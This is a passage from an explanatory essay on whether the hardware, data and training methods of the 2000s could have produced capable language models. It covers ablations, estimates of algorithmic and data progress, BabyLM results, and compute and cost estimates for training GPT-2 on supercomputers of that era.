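| Transformer, 16 layers | 148 million | 25.0 | 0.34 |

Making the old network seven times larger saved 0.75 bits, about a quarter of the total gap to the Transformer. Modernizing the network while it still had only one layer gave the largest improvement, even though the modernized network had fewer parameters.

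That step combines several changes. The modernized network joins the vectors of the last 15 tokens end to end, as the 2000 model did with five, and adds a few vectors that are weighted averages of more distant tokens. It also uses the same table of vectors for the context and the candidates. Sun and Iyyer do not say whether they trained the two old versions with the newer training methods, so it is unclear from their results table how much of the 1.28 bits came from better training and how much from the longer context.

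The experiment also used much more computing power than Bengio and colleagues had. The training settings imply about 20 passes through the corpus, or two billion predictions. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the 16-layer network took at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, up to 430 times as much as the AP News run used.

### What made 16 layers trainable

Sun and Iyyer then removed one part of the 16-layer network at a time:

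| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7 |
| No residual connections | 660 |
| Plain gradient descent instead of Adam | 418.5 |
| No summary of distant tokens | 41.9 |
| No layer normalization | 33.0 |

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output:

output = x + f(x)

Here f is the function the layer computes. Without the added x, the gradient can vanish on its way back through 16 layers, as it does over many steps in a recurrent network. With residual connections, one path through the stack multiplies the gradient by exactly 1, as the memory cell of an LSTM does. Each layer then only has to learn a correction to the vector it receives. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the method for image recognition in 2016.

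Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, made little difference in this one. For each token, it subtracts the average of the vector's numbers from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. The vectors (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Learned parameters then rescale and shift the result.

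Adam changes the training step. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so a parameter with tiny gradients hardly moves. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

θ ← θ + ε × m / √v

The full method also corrects both averages during the first steps and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another a steady gradient of 1. Plain gradient descent moves the second 1,000 times as far as the first, while Adam moves both by about ε. Adam also helps with rare words, whose vectors seldom receive a gradient. Their v stays small, so each gradient they do receive produces a larger step.

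Without residual connections or Adam, the 16-layer network did much worse than even the small old design, which scored 216. The extra layers were of no use without suitable training methods. But these methods would have helped Bengio and colleagues less than the scores of 660 and 418.5 suggest, because their network had a single hidden layer and its gradient did not have to pass through many layers.

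Not having Adam probably made little difference to Bengio's team either. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers with Adam and with plain gradient descent. Gradient descent did very badly when each update combined more than 128 passages. With 64 passages and well-chosen settings, it needed less than twice as much computation as Adam, and they cite an argument that the gap nearly disappears with one passage per update. The 2003 program used even less text per update, a single word. Adam helps mainly with the large batches that modern chips need.

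### Nearby and distant words

Sun and Iyyer also trained both designs with limited context, leaving out the summary of distant tokens. With fewer than about 20 tokens of context, the modernized old design predicted better than the Transformer. Its perplexity fell from 87 with three tokens to about 40 with 50. By then it had levelled off, while the Transformer's was still falling.

Replacing the Transformer's first attention layer with the old method of joining nearby vectors lowered its perplexity from 25.0 to 24.1, so the 2000 model's way of combining its five words was reasonable.

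On LAMBADA, where the last word of a passage depends on the whole passage, the difference was enormous:

| | Modernized old design | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Last word correct, distant context needed | 0.4% | 30.6% |
| Last word correct, control passages | 30.5% | 35.8% |
| Perplexity on the test text | 44.5 | 41.8 |

The two perplexities differ by only 0.09 bits per word, less than the AP News network's lead over the best n-gram model. Most words are fairly easy to predict from the words just before them, so a model can score well on average while failing almost completely on the few that depend on something further back, as the answer to a question usually does. The summary vectors did not help with these words, presumably because averaging over many tokens obscures the one name or object that matters.

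The Transformer's advantage also depended on the corpus. On WikiText-2, which has only two million tokens, the Transformer's validation perplexity was 2% lower than the modernized old design's (117.6 against 120.5). On WikiText-103, which has 103 million tokens, it was 21% lower.

### How much computation newer methods save

Gundlach and colleagues measured the value of newer methods as a saving in computation. If an LSTM needs 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach some loss and a Transformer needs 10¹⁵, the Transformer is ten times as efficient at that loss. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss, L, that each design reached with a given amount of computation, C:

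LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The exponent is larger for the Transformer, so its loss falls faster as C grows. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's computation gives the saving. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies the saving by about 2.4.

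| Training computation | Saving from newer methods |
|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9-fold |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 20-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a large run in 2023 | 3,360-fold |

The last figure is an extrapolation. It is the product of 352 for the change from LSTM to Transformer, 3.7 for Chinchilla's better balance between model size and text, and 2.6 for everything else. The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which compared published models from 2012 to 2023, estimated a 22,000-fold saving. Such comparisons often assume that a method saves the same proportion at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes this, because it had too little data to test it.

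Most individual refinements contributed little. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt the Transformer roughly as it was in 2017, with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Removing such features one at a time from the modern version suggested that together they made it 3.4 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient as the rebuilt one. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Sun and Iyyer's scores for a 16-layer network with one part missing may overstate that part's contribution for the same reason.

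### A run the size of the 2003 one

At the scale of the AP News run, about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that newer methods save a factor of roughly 10 to 15. Their two formulas also give a perplexity per token, e^L, for each design:

| Training computation | LSTM | Modern Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, as in 2003 | 236 | 139 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 119 | 64 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | 25 | 14 |

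With the 2003 budget, the better design lowers perplexity from 236 to 139. By Rosenfeld's rule of thumb, that would have been a remarkable result. But an LSTM with 24 times as much computation reaches 119, and a model with a perplexity of 139 is still far from showing visible language ability. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, trained with far more computation, failed almost every trivia question and arithmetic problem. Modern methods alone would therefore almost certainly not have given Bengio and colleagues a network that impressed a layperson.

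The Transformer's lead in the table is about the same at every scale, between 0.7 and 0.9 bits per token. The saving in computation grows because the LSTM's curve flattens, so the LSTM needs ever larger increases in computation to make up the same difference.

The estimate for 2003 is uncertain, partly because the baseline is an LSTM rather than the 2000 model. On the Penn Treebank, Chelba and colleagues' LSTM beat a network like the 2000 model even with four words of context, so the saving over the older design may well be greater. Gundlach and colleagues also trained their LSTM with a version of Adam and settings from 2017, so their baseline includes some later progress.

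Gundlach and colleagues also used more text relative to model size, training on 40 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP trains a model of about 4 million parameters on 170 million tokens. The AP News network had 12 million parameters and made five passes through 14 million words. Training the smaller model in 2003 would have required twelve times as much text and either a smaller vocabulary or shorter word vectors.

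### Doubts about the large savings

The 3,360-fold saving is much less certain than the figures for small runs. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the trend by more than five orders of magnitude. The exponents might change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of such a change by varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the estimated saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

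A newer relative of the LSTM gives another reason for doubt. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, which has memory cells that can be trained on all positions in parallel. Across 672 training runs, with budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer for the same amount of computation. The group has a stake in the result, since it developed xLSTM and includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's two inventors.

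Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) stayed closer to the original LSTM. In *ParaRNN*, they computed all of a recurrent network's steps together. The program starts with estimates of the hidden states for the whole passage, measures how far they are from satisfying the network's equations, and corrects them all at once. Three rounds of correction were enough. To keep the computation manageable, they simplified the LSTM so that each hidden unit no longer affects the others at the next step. According to Apple's *Large Scale RNNs*, the adapted LSTM with 6.8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a Transformer of about the same size.

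Networks that carry a memory forward may therefore still work at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues used an LSTM with a single layer because a second layer made the small networks worse. A much larger LSTM would probably have had several layers, as Google's did in 2016, and might have scaled better. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and that the field took years to find the right settings for Transformers.

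The saving could also be larger than they estimate. They credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, with a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found savings of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, respectively, and in both the saving grew with scale. It adds that such methods are easier to discover with large budgets, because their advantage over a well-tuned older method is then more obvious.

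### How much came from better text

Gundlach and colleagues used the same web text for every model, so they could not measure the effect of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined Transformer recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training corpora from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice question sets.

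At the largest budget, six years of better recipes cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and six years of better text cut it by a factor of 12. The text improved mainly because it was collected more widely and filtered more strictly. The 2019 corpus resembled GPT-2's. The 2025 corpus drew on far more of the web, and a trained program selected pages likely to improve a model's results.

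Patel and Han measured a joint gain from the two factors of 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. They also suspect that strict filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to spare for poor text. They tested for useful knowledge in English, so filtered educational pages might be less help to a model trained only to predict newspaper articles, as in 2003.

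Estimates of recent progress vary partly because people count different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) looks at a similar case, nanochat, an open program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for a six-hundredth of the cost. It suggests this rough split:

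6 (cheaper hardware) × 8 (better text) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (more efficient use of the chips) = 600

These factors are informed guesses, but they show how the cost can fall greatly with only a modest improvement in the learning method.

Increased computation has contributed far more to the most capable models than efficiency gains from methods known across the industry. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that training computation at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold. It also finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability, so some companies evidently have methods or data that others lack.

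## Modern models trained on as little text as in 2000

Sun and Iyyer trained an old design on modern hardware, with about seven times as much text as the AP News network had. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants can use modern designs and as much computing power as they like, but the Strict track limits them to 100 million words and the Strict-Small track to 10 million. The AP News network was trained on 14 million words, so the Strict-Small track shows roughly what today's methods can get out of a corpus of that size.

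The limits come from research on children. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) put a child's exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, and rounded this up to 100 million. A child encounters ten million words in the first two to five years. The challenge's 2023 corpus is probably easier to learn from than news, because more than half of it was speech or subtitles and about 40% came from sources written for children or suitable for them.

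### A grammar test that needs only probabilities

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of which is acceptable. A pair might be "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model gets the pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 89%. The organisers removed test sentences with words that hardly occur in the smaller corpus, so that a model doesn't fail because of an unfamiliar word. The 2003 network could have been tested this way, but BLiMP only appeared in 2020.

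Most of the winning models build on BERT, a Google Transformer from 2018 that learns by filling gaps. The program hides some of the words in a passage, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. To score a sentence, the program hides each word in turn and combines the probabilities the network gives to the hidden words. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, trains on both gap-filling and next-word prediction. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, report that one part next-word prediction to seven parts gap-filling worked well. Hiding different words on each pass may help when text is scarce, because the same sentence provides a new exercise.

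The table gives the percentage of BLiMP pairs that each model got right. OPT and GPT-2 are ordinary next-word models that the organisers trained for comparison.

| Model | Passes through the text | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2023 | 20 | 63 | 75 |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | over 2,000 (small corpus), over 450 (large) | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | no limit | 81 | 86 |
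| GPT-2, 2026 | 10 | 65 | – |
| GPT-BERT, organisers' version, 2026 | 10 | 72 | – |

Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, scored 84. The 2023 winner scored slightly higher with about 1/20,000 of the text. With a tenth of that text, it came within four points of Llama 2.

### Repetition instead of new text

The early winners needed a great deal of repetition. Two thousand passes through 10 million words amount to 20 billion words of training, compared with 70 million for the five passes of the AP News run. Hu and colleagues found that 2024 entries trained with more computation scored better. The organizers therefore limited entrants to about ten passes from 2025, partly because no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times and partly because the old rules favored well-funded groups.

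Progress mostly stopped under the new limit. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no Strict entry in 2025 beat the organisers' best GPT-BERT model. The winner averaged 58.4 on the language tests, compared with 63.0 for the organisers' model. In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3, one point more than the organisers' best model. The link between computation and scores also largely disappeared in these two tracks.

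The table's last two rows come from the 2026 leaderboard, as *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports it. The organisers had rewritten the test program and changed the corpus since 2024, so the drop from 81 to 72 is not only due to the limit on passes. This version of GPT-BERT also spent nearly all its training on next-word prediction, which makes it the closest modern counterpart of the AP News network in the table. It has 31 million parameters, and the 2025 settings for this model give 9,914 updates of 16,384 tokens each:

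6 × 31 million × 9,914 × 16,384 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

That is about seven times as much as the AP News run. At the speed it reached on AP News, the 2003 cluster would have taken five months. The resulting score is a little over halfway between guessing and human performance.

*Looped GPT-BERT* describes an even smaller network, with 12.2 million parameters, almost as many as the AP News network. The network passes the vectors through the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. It scored 71. A small network and a small corpus are therefore enough to learn a good deal of grammar. The AP News network used its parameters very differently, with only about 30,000 in the hidden layer that combined words.

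The choice between a Transformer and a recurrent network seems to matter little at this scale. Hu and colleagues report that a modern recurrent design did about as well as many Transformers in 2024. Similarly, Sun and Iyyer found that on two million tokens the Transformer was hardly better than the modernized 2000 model.

Training models more like the way children learn has not helped much either. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried some form of curriculum, such as starting with easy sentences, and most saw no consistent gain. In 2024, no entry that trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' models.

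### Little knowledge and no instructions

EWoK, a test of knowledge about the world, also compares the probabilities of two texts. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to a bag of feathers being light than to it being heavy. Most entries in 2024 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached 58.4%. Two years later the highest score in the Strict track was 59.5%, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

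*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) shows the difference between grammar and knowledge in a single design, a Llama-type network with 360 million parameters:

| Training words | Grammar (BLiMP) | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 69.6% | 50.4% |
| 37 million | 74.3% | 50.8% |

The AP News corpus falls between these two sizes. With almost four times as much text, the network got better at grammar but still showed almost no knowledge on the other test.

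*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports several attempts to fix this in a French model trained on 100 million words. They included adding Wikipedia text chosen for the test, adding dictionary definitions, and putting relevant information in the prompt. The scores stayed between 49.9% and 51.0%.

A likely reason is that nearly every sentence illustrates some rule of grammar, so even a small corpus contains many examples of each common rule, while a particular fact may occur once or not at all. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the corpus may lack the knowledge EWoK tests, or that current designs may learn patterns of language more easily than relationships between concepts.

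The small models also have trouble keeping track of a changing situation. In one test, a model is given a description of someone putting things into numbered boxes and taking them out, and has to pick what a particular box contains from five possible answers. The GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words got 19%, while guessing would give 20%. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study of conversation in which models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but still much worse than children. The models were worst at judging how much information an answer should contain.

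These models cannot normally do a new task from an instruction or a few examples. The competition includes GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the organisers gave their own models the task in a prompt, the models often did no better than guessing, so the organisers fine-tuned every entry on labeled examples. After fine-tuning, the 2023 winner, trained on 100 million words, scored 78. Llama 2 scored 84 with only examples in its prompt. The scores are close, but a person could get Llama 2 to do the task just by typing, and a layperson notices that kind of ability.

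Charpentier and colleagues tried prompting again in 2025 and concluded that the corpora were too small. They cite research in which the attention heads needed for learning from a prompt formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ten passes through the larger corpus total a billion words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) still listed learning from a prompt as an open problem for models of this size.

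### Stories in a child's vocabulary

Another way to make the task easier is to restrict the content of the text instead of its amount. *TinyStories* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, observes that models with around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely produce more than a few words of coherent English. Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories, using only words that a child of three or four usually understands. After training on these stories, models with fewer than 10 million parameters, or with only one Transformer layer, could write their own stories several paragraphs long with almost perfect grammar.

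A network about the size of the AP News one can therefore recognizably use language if it only has to deal with a very narrow range of subjects. News is much harder for a small network because it covers politics, sport, business and many other topics.

Nobody could have run this experiment in 2000, because the training text came from models that had learned from hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Plenty of children's stories existed by then, but no large collection used such a restricted vocabulary. The small models benefited from what the large ones had learned about writing simply and coherently. The small models were also Transformers, which could use much more of the preceding text than a network with five words of context. Such a network would have had no access to the hero's name by the next sentence, even in a simple story.

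In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues also restricted the content of the training text, but kept a large amount of it. They filtered web pages down to 88 billion tokens that cover only what American children learn up to fifth grade, and trained models with 0.6 to 5 billion parameters on them. Larger models were better at mathematics problems from those grades and somewhat better at slightly harder ones, but little better at more advanced problems. Neither further training nor examples in the prompt helped much with the advanced problems.

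This supports the view that a model's knowledge depends heavily on what its training text covers, even when there is a lot of text. Coverage severely limited what the AP News network could learn, because Bengio and colleagues had replaced every name in its training text with a symbol.

### Using computation to save text

Large companies now face a similar shortage of text, because their computing power grows much faster than the supply of text on the web. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens with unlimited computation.

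They first tried the obvious methods, repeating the text and enlarging the network. Both helped at first and then led to overfitting. Even when they tuned the number of passes through the text for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was a much stronger version of weight decay, the penalty on large weights that Bengio and colleagues had also used. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one, together with eight passes through the text. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew:

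L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a perplexity per token of about 37 for 300 million parameters and 32 for 1.4 billion. Even an infinitely large model would only lower it to e^3.43, or about 31, because the text is limited.

An ensemble can get below that limit. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start and a different order of passages, and averaged their scores for the next token. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the formula's prediction for one infinitely large model. This may be because each network learns a different subset of the useful cues in the text. Mixing a network with a trigram model had helped in 2000 for a similar reason.

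Large ensembles worked best when each model was slightly overfitted, with more passes over the data and less weight decay than would be best for a single model. Training the models this way lowered the estimated limit for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27.

Kim and colleagues estimate that combining large models with large ensembles could match the standard method with 5.17 times less text. They got this figure by extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but much of the benefit is available in practice. They trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate the predictions of an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

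In a separate test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat the standard method with 73 billion. The saving in data is larger in this test, but the models had already learned from a great deal of other text, so the result is weak evidence about training from scratch.

All of this takes far more computation than researchers had in 2003. One model with 300 million parameters and 16 passes through the text needs:

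6 × 300 million × 16 × 200 million ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is about 1,400 times the AP News run, and an ensemble of eight needs about 11,000 times as much.

### How far text was the limit

Fourteen million words are enough to learn much more grammar than the early networks could. Modern networks have learned a lot of it from 10 million words, and the most successful ones did so by going through the text far more often than was practical in 2003.

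A corpus like AP News was too small for a model to gain broad knowledge or learn from a prompt, and extra computation could not have made up the difference. If the fivefold saving in data also held for such a small corpus, training on its 14 million words would be equivalent to training on about 72 million. BabyLM models trained on 100 million words barely beat guessing on world knowledge, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens.

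But researchers had more text than AP News. By the middle of the decade a billion words were available, and three or four passes through them would have put a network in the range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, where the attention heads for learning from a prompt formed. However, repeated text may not work as well as new text for this.

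## Could a computer of the 2000s have trained GPT-2?

Research groups of the 2000s could collect more text than they could process, but a few institutions had much faster computers. GPT-2, a model from 2019, could write several coherent paragraphs. In an essay, the blogger Dynomight calculates that the fastest computer of the 2000s, a supercomputer in California called BlueGene/L, could have trained it in about six weeks. The calculation assumes that BlueGene/L's programmers knew everything OpenAI knew in 2019, so it shows only that the machine was fast enough.

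### What GPT-2 cost

OpenAI did not publish how much computation GPT-2 took. Dynomight lists four estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Standard formula, one pass through the training text | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Unconfirmed online claim of two days on 256 TPU v3 chips | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| A model of the same size that DeepMind trained on 14 times as much text | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| A study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

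The first estimate is too low, because OpenAI went through the text more than once. The third would be right only if OpenAI made about 14 passes. Dynomight settles on 10²¹ FLOP, which is enough for about five passes and is about 240,000 times the compute used in the AP News run.

In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says GPT-2 was trained for 168 hours on 32 TPU v3s, Google's chips for neural networks. At $8 an hour per chip, this cost about $43,000. To complete 10²¹ FLOP in that time, each chip had to sustain about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is plausible for a TPU v3. Karpathy's program nanochat can now train a model that matches GPT-2 for about $73.

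### BlueGene/L and the fastest machine of 2000

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. In the November 2005 list, TOP500 (2005) gives BlueGene/L a measured speed of 280.6 trillion FLOP per second, out of a theoretical peak of 367 trillion. At the measured speed:

10²¹ / (2.806 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.56 million seconds ≈ 41 days

Most real programs run slower than this test. The NNSA (2006), the US agency that owned the machine, announced that a scientific program had set a record of 207.3 trillion FLOP per second, or 56% of the peak. The program simulated 1,000 atoms of molybdenum and reached that speed with the help of new mathematical libraries that IBM had written for the machine. At that speed, training GPT-2 would have taken 56 days. Another physics program reached only about 20% of the peak, and at that rate the training would have taken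 158 days.

Training a Transformer and running the TOP500 test both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so training could have reached 56% efficiency with enough tuning. A first attempt would probably have been much slower.

In November 2000, when Bengio and colleagues were about to present their model, the fastest machine was ASCI White. TOP500 (2000) lists it at 4.9 trillion FLOP per second, with a peak of 12.3 trillion. The table covers the whole range of estimates for GPT-2:

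| Machine and speed | 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, TOP500 test | 8 days | 41 days | 103 days |
| BlueGene/L, record scientific program | 11 days | 56 days | 140 days |
| BlueGene/L, 20% of peak | 30 days | 158 days | 394 days |
| ASCI White, TOP500 test | 1.2 years | 6.4 years | 16 years |
| ASCI White, 20% of peak | 2.4 years | 13 years | 32 years |

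Starting in 2000 would have been pointless, because a run on BlueGene/L could have started five years later and finished first. Even at full speed, ASCI White would have taken until 2007 to complete a run of 10²¹ FLOP.

ASCI White could have trained a smaller model, though. At its measured speed, it would have taken about six months to train the first GPT, from 2018, and 14 minutes to do the arithmetic of the AP News run. The cluster that Bengio and colleagues used in 2003 would have taken almost 14,000 years to train GPT-2.

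### Memory and communication

GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up 6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Training with Adam also requires a gradient and two running averages for every parameter, which brings the total to 24 gigabytes. BlueGene/L had 32 terabytes of memory, over a thousand times as much, but *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) explains that this memory was spread over 65,536 nodes with 512 megabytes each. One copy of GPT-2, with its gradients and running averages, would have filled at least 47 nodes, not counting the hidden values that backpropagation needs.

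Suppose that 128 nodes share one copy. The machine then has room for 512 copies, and each can work on a different passage of 1,024 tokens. The arithmetic for one update is:

6 × 1.5 billion × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

This is slightly more than the whole AP News run, and it takes 23 seconds at the speed of the record scientific program. The copies then have to add up their gradients. Each node holds about 12 million parameters, whose gradients take up 47 megabytes. Sending these and receiving the totals takes about half a second over one of the machine's 1.4-gigabit links, so this step would not have been a problem. A real program would most likely have lost time because the 128 nodes of each copy also have to exchange intermediate results at every layer, which creates much more traffic.

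ASCI White had fewer, larger nodes. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001*, it had 512 nodes and six terabytes of memory, or about 12 gigabytes per node. GPT-2 would have fit in the memory of a few nodes, so speed was the only real obstacle.

### Price

IBM (2002) announced a $290 million contract for two machines, BlueGene/L and ASCI Purple, so Dynomight's price of $290 million for BlueGene/L alone is too high. But it can serve as an upper limit. If BlueGene/L had cost that much and lasted five years, 56 days of its time would have been worth about $9 million, around 200 times what GPT-2 cost in 2019.

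Electricity alone would have cost more than OpenAI's entire bill. The machine drew 1,433 kilowatts, which comes to 1.9 million kilowatt-hours over 56 days. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would have cost about $115,000.

A government could easily have paid $9 million for one training run, but that was more than a university group working on language could afford. Besides, the machine's owner had bought it to simulate nuclear weapons.

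### Forty gigabytes of text

GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text come to nearly 7 billion words, assuming six characters per word, including the space. Gigaword and the English Wikipedia of 2008 together had about 1.6 billion.

OpenAI's method of choosing pages by their Reddit scores was not available either. Reddit's posts go back only to 2005, according to OpenWebText2, an open project that repeated the collection.

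But there was plenty of other text. In February 2001, Google (2001) announced that it had bought an archive of more than 500 million messages from Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups. By May, the collection had grown to 650 million messages and over a terabyte, according to Writers Write's *Google Provides Access to Full Usenet Archives* (2001). That is at least 25 times as much as GPT-2's training text. Much of it must have been unsuitable, since people post advertisements and quote earlier messages in their replies, but one part in 25 would have been enough. The messages also formed discussions in which answers came after questions, an order missing from the shuffled sentences of the One Billion Word Benchmark.

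A few years later, Google's translation researchers had two trillion tokens of text, most of it from the web. They would still have needed a way to pick out the good pages, perhaps by using links between websites as OpenAI later used links on Reddit. So Google, at least, could have assembled the text by 2005, but it did not have BlueGene/L, a supercomputer that belonged to a weapons laboratory.

### The largest run possible in 2012

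In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a network that recognized objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. The training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards made for computer games. Epoch AI later asked how large a training run someone could have done on such cards with an unlimited budget.

Adding more cards eventually stops helping, because the cards spend more and more time waiting for data from each other. In Epoch AI's simulation, which accounts for these delays, a three-month run could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train a model as big as GPT-4, before efficiency fell below 80% of the maximum. The run would have needed 16 million cards, which would have cost about $5 billion at $300 each.

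Some of the inputs are guesses, including the delays within the network and how close the cards come to their official speed. The price covers only the cards. At about 240 watts each, they would have drawn nearly 4 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. The result shows that communication between chips did not rule out such a run in 2012, but nobody could realistically have built the cluster.

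GPT-2 was a much easier target. A GTX 580 can perform up to 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. If it sustained 40% of that for three months (7.8 million seconds), the number of cards needed would be:

10²¹ / (1.58 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 200

Roughly 200 graphics cards at $300 each would have cost $60,000, which a well-funded university group could have afforded seven years before OpenAI released GPT-2. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so a copy of GPT-2 would have had to be split among at least eight of them.

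### A Transformer on a PDP-11

Computers much older than those of the 2000s can train a small Transformer. In *ATTN/11* (2026), a programmer who goes by dbrll describes training one on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer from a line introduced in 1970. The network has one layer, one attention head and 1,216 parameters, about a millionth as many as GPT-2.

The network learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits. Given 4 7 4 9 6 3 6 5, for instance, it outputs 5 6 3 6 9 4 7 4. To do this, it has to learn that the first output should copy the last input, the second output the second-to-last input, and so on, whatever the digits are. It therefore learned very little beyond where to attend, which is the part of the task that attention was designed for. It receives all eight digits at once and never predicts what comes next in a text, so it is not a language model.

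After 350 training steps, which took five and a half minutes, it got all ten test sequences right. An earlier version in Fortran would have taken about six and a half hours. Hand-picking separate learning rates for different parts of the network cut that to an estimated two and a half hours. The rest of the reduction came with the final version, which dbrll wrote in assembly language using fixed-point arithmetic. The program had to fit in 32 kilobytes, so dbrll used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, whose running averages would have tripled the memory needed for the parameters. Tables of precomputed values replaced the exponentials in the softmax.

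The demonstration shows that attention does not depend on modern hardware. A researcher in the 1970s could have tried it if anyone had thought of it. But an ordinary program can reverse digits in a few lines, so the result would hardly have persuaded that researcher to build a larger version for text.

### Hardware as the explanation

One of the two main explanations for why nobody trained such a model earlier is hardware efficiency, meaning how much computation a given amount of money buys. In MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (May 2026), Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson draw on a talk by the economist Neil Thompson to argue that this was the main limit on AI over the past 70 years.

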